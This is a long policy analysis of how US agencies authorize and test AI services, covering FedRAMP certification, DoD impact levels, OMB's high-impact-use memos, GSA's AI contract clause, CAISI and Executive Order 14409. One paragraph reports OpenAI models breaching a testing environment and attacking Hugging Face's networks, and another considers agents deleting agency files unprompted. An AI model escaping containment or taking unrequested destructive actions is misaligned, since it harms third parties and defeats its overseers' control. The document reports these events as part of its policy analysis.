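On November 2, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities were asking Congress to use the bill to extend an expiring cybersecurity law. Lawmakers could therefore still add or drop AI provisions. To change how DoD tests the models on GenAI.mil, they could move up the dates in section 1533 or require a new assessment whenever DoD replaces a model.

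## Cloud authorization of AI services

Most AI services that US agencies buy get one outside security evaluation. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration (GSA), oversees this evaluation for cloud services, meaning software that runs on a company's computers and that customers use over the internet. These include chatbot subscriptions and platforms that offer models through an API. As in other security authorizations, assessors check whether someone could steal, alter or block access to the government's data, not whether the model's answers are correct.

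FedRAMP began in 2011, but Congress wrote it into law only at the end of 2022, and guidance in 2024 required an overhaul. *The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* cautions that nearly everything published about the earlier program no longer applies. FedRAMP's new rulebook came out in June 2026 and becomes mandatory for services already in the program in January 2027, with some grace periods.

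### The assessor and the agency

FedRAMP used to sort services by the harm a breach could do: Low, Moderate or High. In May 2026 it renamed these levels Classes B, C and D, and added a Class A for companies working toward one of the others. Many companies still advertise the old levels. FedRAMP also began calling its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the old word invited confusion with the "authorization to operate" that each agency issues for itself. According to Elevate Consult, a consultancy, a higher class means the provider has supplied broader and deeper evidence, not necessarily that its security is better.

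Applicants for Classes B, C and D must submit an assessment no more than three months old from an outside firm that FedRAMP recognizes. FedRAMP (2026) lets Class A applicants rely on a recent audit under another security framework. FedRAMP instructs assessors to check whether the provider did what it documented and whether that produces the intended result. Assessors inspect settings, watch live processes and question the provider's engineers. This is far more access than most outside researchers get to an AI company, though the assessors use it to study the company's defenses.

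The provider pays for all this, so an assessor has the same reason to please its client as any other contractor a developer hires. It also needs FedRAMP's recognition to stay in business, which presumably discourages leniency. But FedRAMP has decided not to collect or publish assessors' prices, according to Elevate Consult, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of an assessor's income comes from one AI company. Assessors may also advise the provider on improving its security, and may then have to judge whether their own advice worked.

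After a service is certified, an agency official must still accept the risk and sign an authorization to operate before the agency can use it. On FedRAMP's older path, one agency sponsors the service and signs first, and others reuse the evidence. A newer path needs no sponsor. On both paths, agencies can rely on the existing assessment instead of paying for another, which saves a great deal of work. But anything the first assessor didn't examine may go unexamined at every later agency.

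### FedRAMP 20x and priority for chatbots

The older kind of assessment, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls and checks a long list of controls. FedRAMP 20x, which started in 2025, instead uses "key security indicators" that describe results. For example, the provider must maintain a list of events to log and keep checking that it logs them. Much of the checking is automatic. Class C services need at least two automated checks for each indicator, and Class D services will need four. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*.

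Automated checks suit cloud software, which can change several times a week. A program can confirm every hour that a database is still encrypted, while an annual inspection might miss months of exposure. But these checks work best for facts that a computer can read from a system's settings.

In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services for authorization. To qualify, a service had to be intended for routine use by federal workers and meet conditions on login controls, separation of customer data and availability through GSA's contracts (FedRAMP, 2025). The provider also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It had to be able to meet FedRAMP's 20x requirements within two months. None of the conditions concerned the quality of the service's answers, unless agencies' demand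 counts as evidence of it.

ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and Perplexity, an AI search service, was second. OpenAI planned to finish in early November 2025. FedRAMP's entry for ChatGPT Enterprise lists a certification date of January 9, 2026, after a government shutdown, and OpenAI (2026) announced certification at the Moderate level in April. OpenAI used the pilot version of 20x. According to FedRAMP's changelog, it announced its first full 20x certification at Class C only in November 2026.

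### Approved services and DoD's impact levels

DoD has its own scale for cloud services. Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 is for data classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency gives a service a provisional authorization at one of these levels. A DoD organization that wants to use the service then needs an authorization to operate for its own system.

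Several developers reach the higher levels through another company's cloud. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reported approvals for Claude and Meta's Llama on Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' models. OpenAI and Nvidia models followed a year later, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The table also draws on Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft (2025) and FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*.

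| Service | Approval |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | FedRAMP Low (Class B) |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | FedRAMP Moderate (Class C) |
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High (Class D) |
| Gemini for Government | FedRAMP High (Class D) |
| Llama, OpenAI and Nvidia models on Bedrock | FedRAMP High, DoD Levels 4 and 5 |
| Claude on Bedrock | FedRAMP High, DoD Levels 4, 5 and 6 |
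| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | DoD Level 6 |

A listing in this table shows only where a model may handle data. For example, Claude is available on Amazon's cloud for Secret data, but a supply-chain designation excludes Anthropic from the DoD purchases it covers.

### Project Gatekeeper

Getting an authorization to operate can take months. On October 23, 2026, the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a platform where companies can submit code for automated security tests, even before they bid for a contract. The Army's acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, wants companies to be able to log in, submit their code and get a "green check mark" within minutes (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Users currently need a DoD access card, but the Army plans to open the platform to the wider public.

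The Army runs these tests, which is an improvement on letting the seller choose the tester, as FedRAMP does. The Army wants the software quickly, but David Wright, one of its chief architects, said the aim was not to lessen the security requirements.

The Army also plans to add frontier models, which it hasn't named, to the platform. They would strengthen the existing security tools, combine the tools' reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. This could well improve the testing, since a model can read far more code than a human reviewer. But a model that ranks a serious flaw too low could delay its repair, and someone would have to measure how often that happens. Using a model to help review code from its own developer or a competitor could also create a conflict of interest.

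Gatekeeper won't fill the gap in testing the AI itself, because a language model's behavior comes mainly from its weights, and scanning the surrounding code reveals little about them.

### What the controls cover

The security review is thorough. The Rev5 lists contain about 155 controls for Class B and more than 320 for Class C. Providers must manage user accounts, encrypt data, log events, fix flaws and hire people to try to break into their systems. Their data centers must also have emergency lighting and fire protection.

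No control on the Class B or Class C list mentions AI, though an assessor could choose to apply some of them to a model. Class C includes "Red Team Exercises" and "Developer Testing and Evaluation", and a good penetration tester might try to trick a chatbot into revealing another user's files. But the listed additions to developer testing are code analysis and the study of threats and vulnerabilities. An assessor could complete the list without testing the model on the work it will do.

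The scope of the assessment explains much of this. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes whatever handles federal customer data or is likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model can tell a veteran the wrong filing deadline, or be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, without harming any of these.

Unwanted autonomous action by an AI agent, such as deleting an agency's files, arguably falls within scope because it damages the availability of federal data. Access controls and logs would limit the damage and help investigators afterward, but no listed control requires anyone to measure how often an agent takes unrequested actions.

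In July 2026, OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a breach from a testing environment. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded by telling AI developers to put serious security resources into testing, and said that careless companies did not belong in the federal marketplace. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got access to GPT-5.6 later that month.

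MITRE's *SAFE-AI* proposes a way to account for AI-specific threats, such as poisoned data and deceptive inputs, when choosing and assessing security controls. That would improve the security review, but it would not test accuracy. FedRAMP is probably the wrong place for such a test, because accuracy depends on the task, and one authorization reused by many agencies can't establish that a model is good at all of their tasks.

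### A model called through an API

An agency that inspects factories might build a tool to summarize its inspection reports. The tool would send each report to a model on Amazon Bedrock, in the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work.

The agency first has to choose a route to the model that is covered by an authorization, because the same model may also be sold through routes that are not. Claude on Bedrock's government cloud is covered, but Anthropic notes that the Claude Enterprise subscription sold on Amazon's online marketplace is not. OpenAI likewise requires API customers who need FedRAMP compliance to send their requests through a designated government route.

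On the right route, the agency inherits security controls from Amazon, which guards the buildings, patches the servers and encrypts the traffic. An outside assessor has already checked these controls. The agency remains responsible for its own part of the tool, including who can log in, where the summaries go and whether its own code is secure. An agency official then authorizes the whole tool to operate.

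The model mostly inherits its status from the platform. Anthropic says that models are software components and that FedRAMP certifies only cloud services, so Claude itself has no certification. Amazon lists approved models by version, but a listing doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has tested that version. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in a footnote that the certification for these models includes secure transmission, the environment they run in, access controls, encryption and monitoring, which are all features of the platform.

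Now suppose the developer releases a new version and Amazon adds it. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider must decide what kind of change this is:

- A move to a different certification class needs a new assessment.
- Routine maintenance needs no notice.
- A "transformative" change needs notice at least 30 business days before work starts, with final plans at least 10 business days before.
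- Anything else significant is "adaptive", and the provider has until 10 business days after finishing to tell its customers.

FedRAMP lists adding models to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that the addition doesn't expose federal data to new services. A new model version therefore counts as a significant change, but an agency could use it for two weeks before the notice arrives. The notice must describe the change, its effect on customers and any new security risks, but need not include a comparison of the new model's answers with the old one's. FedRAMP can require advance approval of changes only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider.

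OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to federal customers one day after its public release on July 9, under the company's existing certification. By comparison, DoD's deadline is 30 days.

For security purposes, it makes sense to treat the swap as a modest change, because the servers, encryption and access rules may all stay the same. FedRAMP gives more attention to a new AI capability, and classes it as transformative, if it affects federal data in a different way, such as by training on that data or sending it to a new outside service. Even then, FedRAMP only recommends an outside review before the change, and only for security decisions that need human judgment.

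When Anthropic added its coding and desktop agents to Claude for Government in July, it prepared a formal change notification and a summary of a penetration test, which customers can read under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) explains that the model runs in the certified cloud while the desktop program works with files on the agency's own computers. FedRAMP's scope excludes much of the software that agencies install and manage themselves, so the agency may be responsible for assessing the desktop program.

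The factory inspectors have more control over model updates than people who use a ready-made chatbot, because software that calls a model through an API usually specifies the version. They can keep the old version while it remains available, run both versions on a few hundred past reports, and check whether the new one omits more safety violations. Amazon's certification remains valid even if they skip this comparison.

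## Chatbots for US civilian agencies

Security authorization establishes that a chatbot can handle an agency's data safely. At civilian agencies, the requirement to test its answers as well depends mainly on what staff use it for. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set that rule in April 2025. By the end of that September, agencies could get any of four leading chatbots for a dollar or less.

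### The dollar deals

GSA signed an agreement with OpenAI a day after announcing that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had joined its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts from which agencies can order (Government Executive, *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*, 2025). Under the deal, announced in August 2025, an agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, however many employees used it (GSA, 2025). The schedule price had been $191 per user (Washington Examiner, *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). GSA soon made similar deals for Claude, Gemini and Grok, and opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies.

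An agency about to spend $191,000 has a reason to compare products and ask hard questions. When the price is $1, it can more easily agree to buy and find uses later. GSA intended something like this. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition.

The trial period is now ending. GSA has announced a second ChatGPT agreement, which will run for 27 months from October 1, 2026. Agencies will pay for what they use at half the normal price, with no minimum order. GSA says its AI deals have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

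Agencies can also lose access to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to how well it works. GSA removed Anthropic from the civilian schedules in the dispute over military use. It reversed the removal on April 3, 2026, after a court injunction, according to Capture Corner, a guide for contractors.

### How a use becomes high-impact

The main rule is OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a Biden-era memo but kept the idea of minimum safeguards for the riskiest uses. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both versions to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

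AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" condition, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, and deciding who gets federal benefits.

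The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. OMB acknowledges that AI can be part of a listed decision process without being a principal basis for the result. An official who reaches that conclusion must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must generally publish a summary. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time.

Before an agency begins a high-impact use of AI, it must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. After deployment, it must monitor the AI, train the people who operate it, and offer those affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate. The agency must stop any use that does not comply.

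OMB also states that the memo creates no rights for the public. A claimant who found that an agency had skipped the test probably couldn't rely on the memo in court, so enforcement is mostly up to the agency and OMB.

### What an agency must ask when it buys

A companion memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), requires teams buying AI to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, make an initial judgment about whether any are likely to be high-impact. This is easy for a tool that reads X-rays but harder for a chatbot, because the team has to guess how thousands of employees will use it.

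Agencies must also test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must let the agency evaluate performance regularly, and vendors must provide the access and time needed for independent evaluation. The agency must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then monitor the testing closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to check or reproduce, if practicable.

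These terms are fairly strong, but they apply only to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to renewals after that date. The first ChatGPT deal came almost two months earlier.

### From drafting letters to ranking claims

Suppose a benefits agency orders a chatbot to help staff draft letters. The purchasing team concludes that the use isn't high-impact, because a caseworker decides each claim before the chatbot writes anything. The agency needs a security authorization, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to do a pre-deployment test or an impact assessment.

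Even using a chatbot for correspondence can require testing, because OMB's list includes translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. If a caseworker pastes in a claimant's letter in Vietnamese and decides the claim largely from the English version, the agency should have tested the chatbot's translations first, though the caseworker probably sees this as ordinary correspondence work.

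Six months later there is a backlog. A supervisor gives the chatbot 300 claims and asks it to rank them by how likely they are to qualify. Staff start at the top. If the ranking largely determines who gets paid first, or whose claim is checked more closely for fraud, it is a principal basis for a decision about benefits. In that case, testing was required before the supervisor used the ranking on real claims. The supervisor might reply that staff still read every file and the chatbot only sets the order. That could be a fair reading, but someone has to make the case to the chief AI officer in writing.

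Someone first has to notice that the use has changed. M-25-21 makes the chief AI officer responsible for a process that identifies high-impact uses, but only the supervisor and the staff know about this change. The contracting office and the security team have no reason to look, because the agency has not bought anything and the software is the same. OMB told agencies that they should have a policy on generative AI by the end of 2025, and a good one would tell staff to ask before using a chatbot on claims. Even so, that rule works only if a supervisor with a backlog reports a practice that the agency may then have to stop.

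A simple test would be for agency staff to run the chatbot on several hundred closed claims and compare its ranking with the final decisions, including those reversed on appeal. They could also shuffle the claims and run it again to see whether the order of the files affects the result. OMB allows agencies to test a model this way when they cannot inspect it. OMB also lets an agency send test data to the vendor and get results back, which is much weaker because the vendor sees the questions and runs the test itself.

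### Who reviews the test

The impact assessment must include comments from an independent reviewer within the agency "who has not been involved in the development" of the AI. This condition makes sense for software an agency builds itself. But when an outside company developed the chatbot, almost anyone at the agency satisfies the literal wording, including a colleague of the supervisor who wants the ranking.

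The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments before signing, but may sign even if the reviewer objects. OMB encourages agencies to give that job to someone accountable for the program's outcome, who will understand the work but also want to clear the backlog.

The agency's testers and reviewer would be independent of the company that built the chatbot, but OMB does not require them to be independent of the people who want to use it. For more independence, an agency can send the review to another bureau or its statisticians, and it probably should for a tool that affects thousands of benefit claims.

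Appeals offer partial protection. A claimant whom the agency turns down can challenge the decision, but a person ranked 290th out of 300 may just wait longer without learning that a chatbot was involved.

### Four ways out

Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The supervisor could have asked to rank the 300 claims as a pilot, and the chief AI officer would then at least have known about the ranking.

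Waivers are harder to get. The chief AI officer must find in writing that applying a safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver where the law allows. The main weakness is that the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI adoption.

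Neither memo covers AI used as a component of a national security system, but DoD as a whole is not exempt. If a DoD personnel office used GenAI.mil to rank job applicants, M-25-21 would probably apply, unless GenAI.mil counted as a national security system.

The last exception is for common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Under M-25-22, it depends on whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A chatbot fails the second test. A word processor that corrects spelling would usually pass both, but it would probably lose the exception if people came to use it mainly for its AI functions.

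M-25-21 also excludes such products from its definition of an "AI system". But its testing requirements apply to high-impact uses of AI, so an agency that used an assistant built into its spreadsheet software to rank claims would be unwise to rely on that exclusion.

### What the public record can reveal

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses complied. Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, although DoD doesn't have to list individual uses. Agencies with no waivers must say so publicly.

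Inventories are useful for tracking growth. GAO found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in the 2023 inventories to 282 in 2024, before the dollar deals. Inventories are much less useful for finding uses that agencies have not classified, because each agency decides what to list and how to label it. For example, if an agency uses a chatbot to draft letters and rank claims but doesn't report the ranking, the inventory will list only the letter drafting.

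An inspector general can examine AI tools regardless of how they are labeled. In January 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI chat tools used in patient care. The warning did not establish that a chatbot had harmed a patient. As in the benefits example, though, general-purpose tools were being used where mistakes can be serious.

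### What vendors must disclose

In December 2025 OMB added a third memo, M-26-04, to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. Agencies that buy large language models must require them to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also get basic documentation from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a model or system card, which is the developer's own description of the model, usually with some test results.

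GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have required contractors to provide, on request, existing documents on a system's known biases, limitations and performance, along with anything else the agency needed for its impact assessment. The government could have run automated tests at any time on the system as its own users received it, using benchmarks it did not have to reveal. The contractor would have had to supply the tools for these tests.

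The draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies. Tillipman describes this as extending DoD's demand for "any lawful use" to civilian agencies.

Industry objected, and GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA issued a revised draft on June 17. The law firm PilieroMazza explains that the draft covered only language models that process government data, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that it exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. In August, Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source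 AI.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, which let it take effect on October 19 without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It covers chatbots, AI agents, and document or productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause can therefore apply to office software that falls under OMB's exception for common commercial products.

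### A right to test, but no duty

The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments. These can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

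If an agency ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order. That would be 25 cents on a $1 order, so the cap will matter more now that agencies are starting to pay by use.

Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause also requires a contractor, before retiring a model, to use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The benefits agency could use that time to run its closed claims through both and see whether the ranking gets worse. Zava notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company controls the model, the contractor need only tell the agency about the retirement within five business days of hearing about it, and use best efforts to provide the successor once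 it becomes available.

Contractors must also report material changes that make a model less truthful, less effective or more biased, or that weaken its safeguards. The seven-day deadline starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may already have used the altered model for weeks. The notice must describe how the contractor evaluated the change, which might help the agency's testers decide what to check.

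However, the clause only reserves a right to test. Zava argues that a buyer without its own test cases gains little from an evaluation period, and many small agencies probably have none. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### NIST's evaluation platform

NIST may be able to provide part of what those agencies lack. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see that data, the scores should be more trustworthy than public benchmark scores.

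No purchasing rule appears to require agencies to use the platform. OMB's three memos and GSA's March draft all predate it, and published accounts of the final clause mention only benchmarks that the government chooses. Under that wording, an agency could choose NIST's benchmarks. It could also ask for a model's NIST results when comparing products.

A shared evaluation would save each agency from repeating the same general tests, and NIST has no backlog of claims to clear. But a grade on a general task, such as summarizing documents, would be little evidence of how well the chatbot would rank claims under the benefits agency's own eligibility rules, so the agency would still have to test it on closed cases.

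## Executive Order 14409 and testing before release

Every route described so far begins with a government that wants to buy or use AI. Testing can also begin earlier, when a developer decides to release a model, regardless of who later buys it. In the US, federal testing before release depends mostly on the developer's cooperation, first under agreements with CAISI and, since June 2026, also under Executive Order 14409.

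### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST says the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. They also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

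The administration has since renamed CAISI as CAISSI. Its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. Any product improvements that follow are voluntary, so a developer that learns its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

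The public learns little from this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has published some assessments, including one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. But in August Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026) described the center in November as still silent and without a permanent leader.

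Burke also reports that the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of the White House's offices. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

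CAISI would benefit from more funding. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit based on the auditors' own evidence would cost $1 million or more, so CAISI could fund at most about 10 a year if it did nothing else. Its evaluations are narrower than such audits, which helps explain how it had completed more than 40 by May.

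Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models. The US administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

### What the order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that, in the White House text, works roughly like this:

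1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
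4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does. The order sets no minimum and no interval between the partners' access and public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance requirement for new models. It would give the NSA no power to stop a release, even if the agency found during the 30 days that the model could break into power stations.

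The process could still do a lot of good. A developer may not know how its model performs against the kinds of networks that the NSA defends, and the NSA can tell it. Electricity companies and banks could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals get access to it.

The NSA is independent of the developers, but as an intelligence agency it might want to use a model that is unusually good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses, and warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract hackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify. The public also has no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when the government sets standards.

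### A finished framework that nobody has published

The administration finished its framework for voluntary access by the August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this two days later and said the White House would discuss the framework with industry partners that week, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

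The White House previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies. Drawing on reporting by Semafor, Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly not in that group.

On September 9, more than 25 organizations, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them shape the rules in their favor. It adds that Congress is writing AI legislation without full access to the administration's approach.

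The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train models to do well or badly on them. A list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA most would also interest other governments. The coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts. But these reasons hardly apply to basic procedure, such as how long the government keeps a model, which officials can use it and whether the developer gets the results in writing.

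The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has refused to release information about it. There appears to be no public record of the NSA designating a covered model or of a developer handing one over under the framework, though either could have happened in secret.

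### What the order misses

The access period is counted back from a planned release, so it never starts for a model that a developer keeps for its own use. Such a model can still do harm, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A developer may consult the government about a model under development but is not required to.

Developers can also refuse early access after a release is planned. If they do, the NSA can still assess the model but might have to wait until it is public. Foreign developers have more reason to refuse. Ropes & Gray notes that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country, and that a Chinese company is especially unlikely to do it.

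Early access matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows that the government can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model has access to it too.

The order is less clear about updates. It doesn't specify how much a covered model must change before the NSA should see it again, though the unpublished framework might. For example, a developer could give a covered model further training two months after release and make it much better at writing attack code. CAISI's agreements allow further assessment after release, so CAISI could catch the improvement if it had the staff to look. DoD, meanwhile, wants to be able to deploy each new model within 30 days of its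 public release.

The order's threshold measures only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone culture a dangerous virus would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could examine it for biological risks if the developer had an agreement and chose to provide it. A benefits agency buying the model would still be responsible for testing how well it ranks claims, because neither process would measure that.

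### Whether a government contractor can refuse

The order does not make participation a condition of any contract, but TechTarget suggests it may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Ropes & Gray expects something similar to happen gradually, because when most large companies join a voluntary scheme, it can become the standard for judging those that haven't.

Even without a licensing system, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA is part of DoD, which tried to cut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company refused a contract term. A developer with a large DoD agreement would probably consider that before refusing to show the NSA a new model.

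None of this proves that the administration has threatened anyone over the framework. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, including free testing by hacking experts. But any pressure would work best on companies that already sell to the government, less well on a start-up with only private customers, and hardly at all on a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online. So whether a system is tested may depend on who the developer's customers are, even though the test is supposed to come before any sale.

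### A proposal for outside assessors

The NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu argues that combining these roles weakens the framework's credibility, because no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although they get the most advanced models before their competitors do.

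Liu proposes that DoD designate federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These nonprofit organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, work for the government under long-term agreements. They would act as intermediaries between developers and agencies, much as FedRAMP's assessors do between cloud providers and their customers. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

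The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would require more time and resources. It considers this manageable because the centers already have DoD contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That reasoning is more convincing about money than about time, because the government has at most 30 days with a model. An outside assessor would have to work alongside the NSA or use up part of the NSA's time.

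These centers don't depend on developers for money, which is an advantage over FedRAMP's assessors, whom the provider pays. But they do depend on the government. Hegseth's reorganization of DOT&E, for example, stopped the Institute for Defense Analyses' support contract. A center that DoD pays would be well placed to notice that an NSA benchmark is badly designed, but it might hesitate to tell the agency.

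### The Joint Commitment

In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". Six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The commitment had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early December.

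The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports that, by the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

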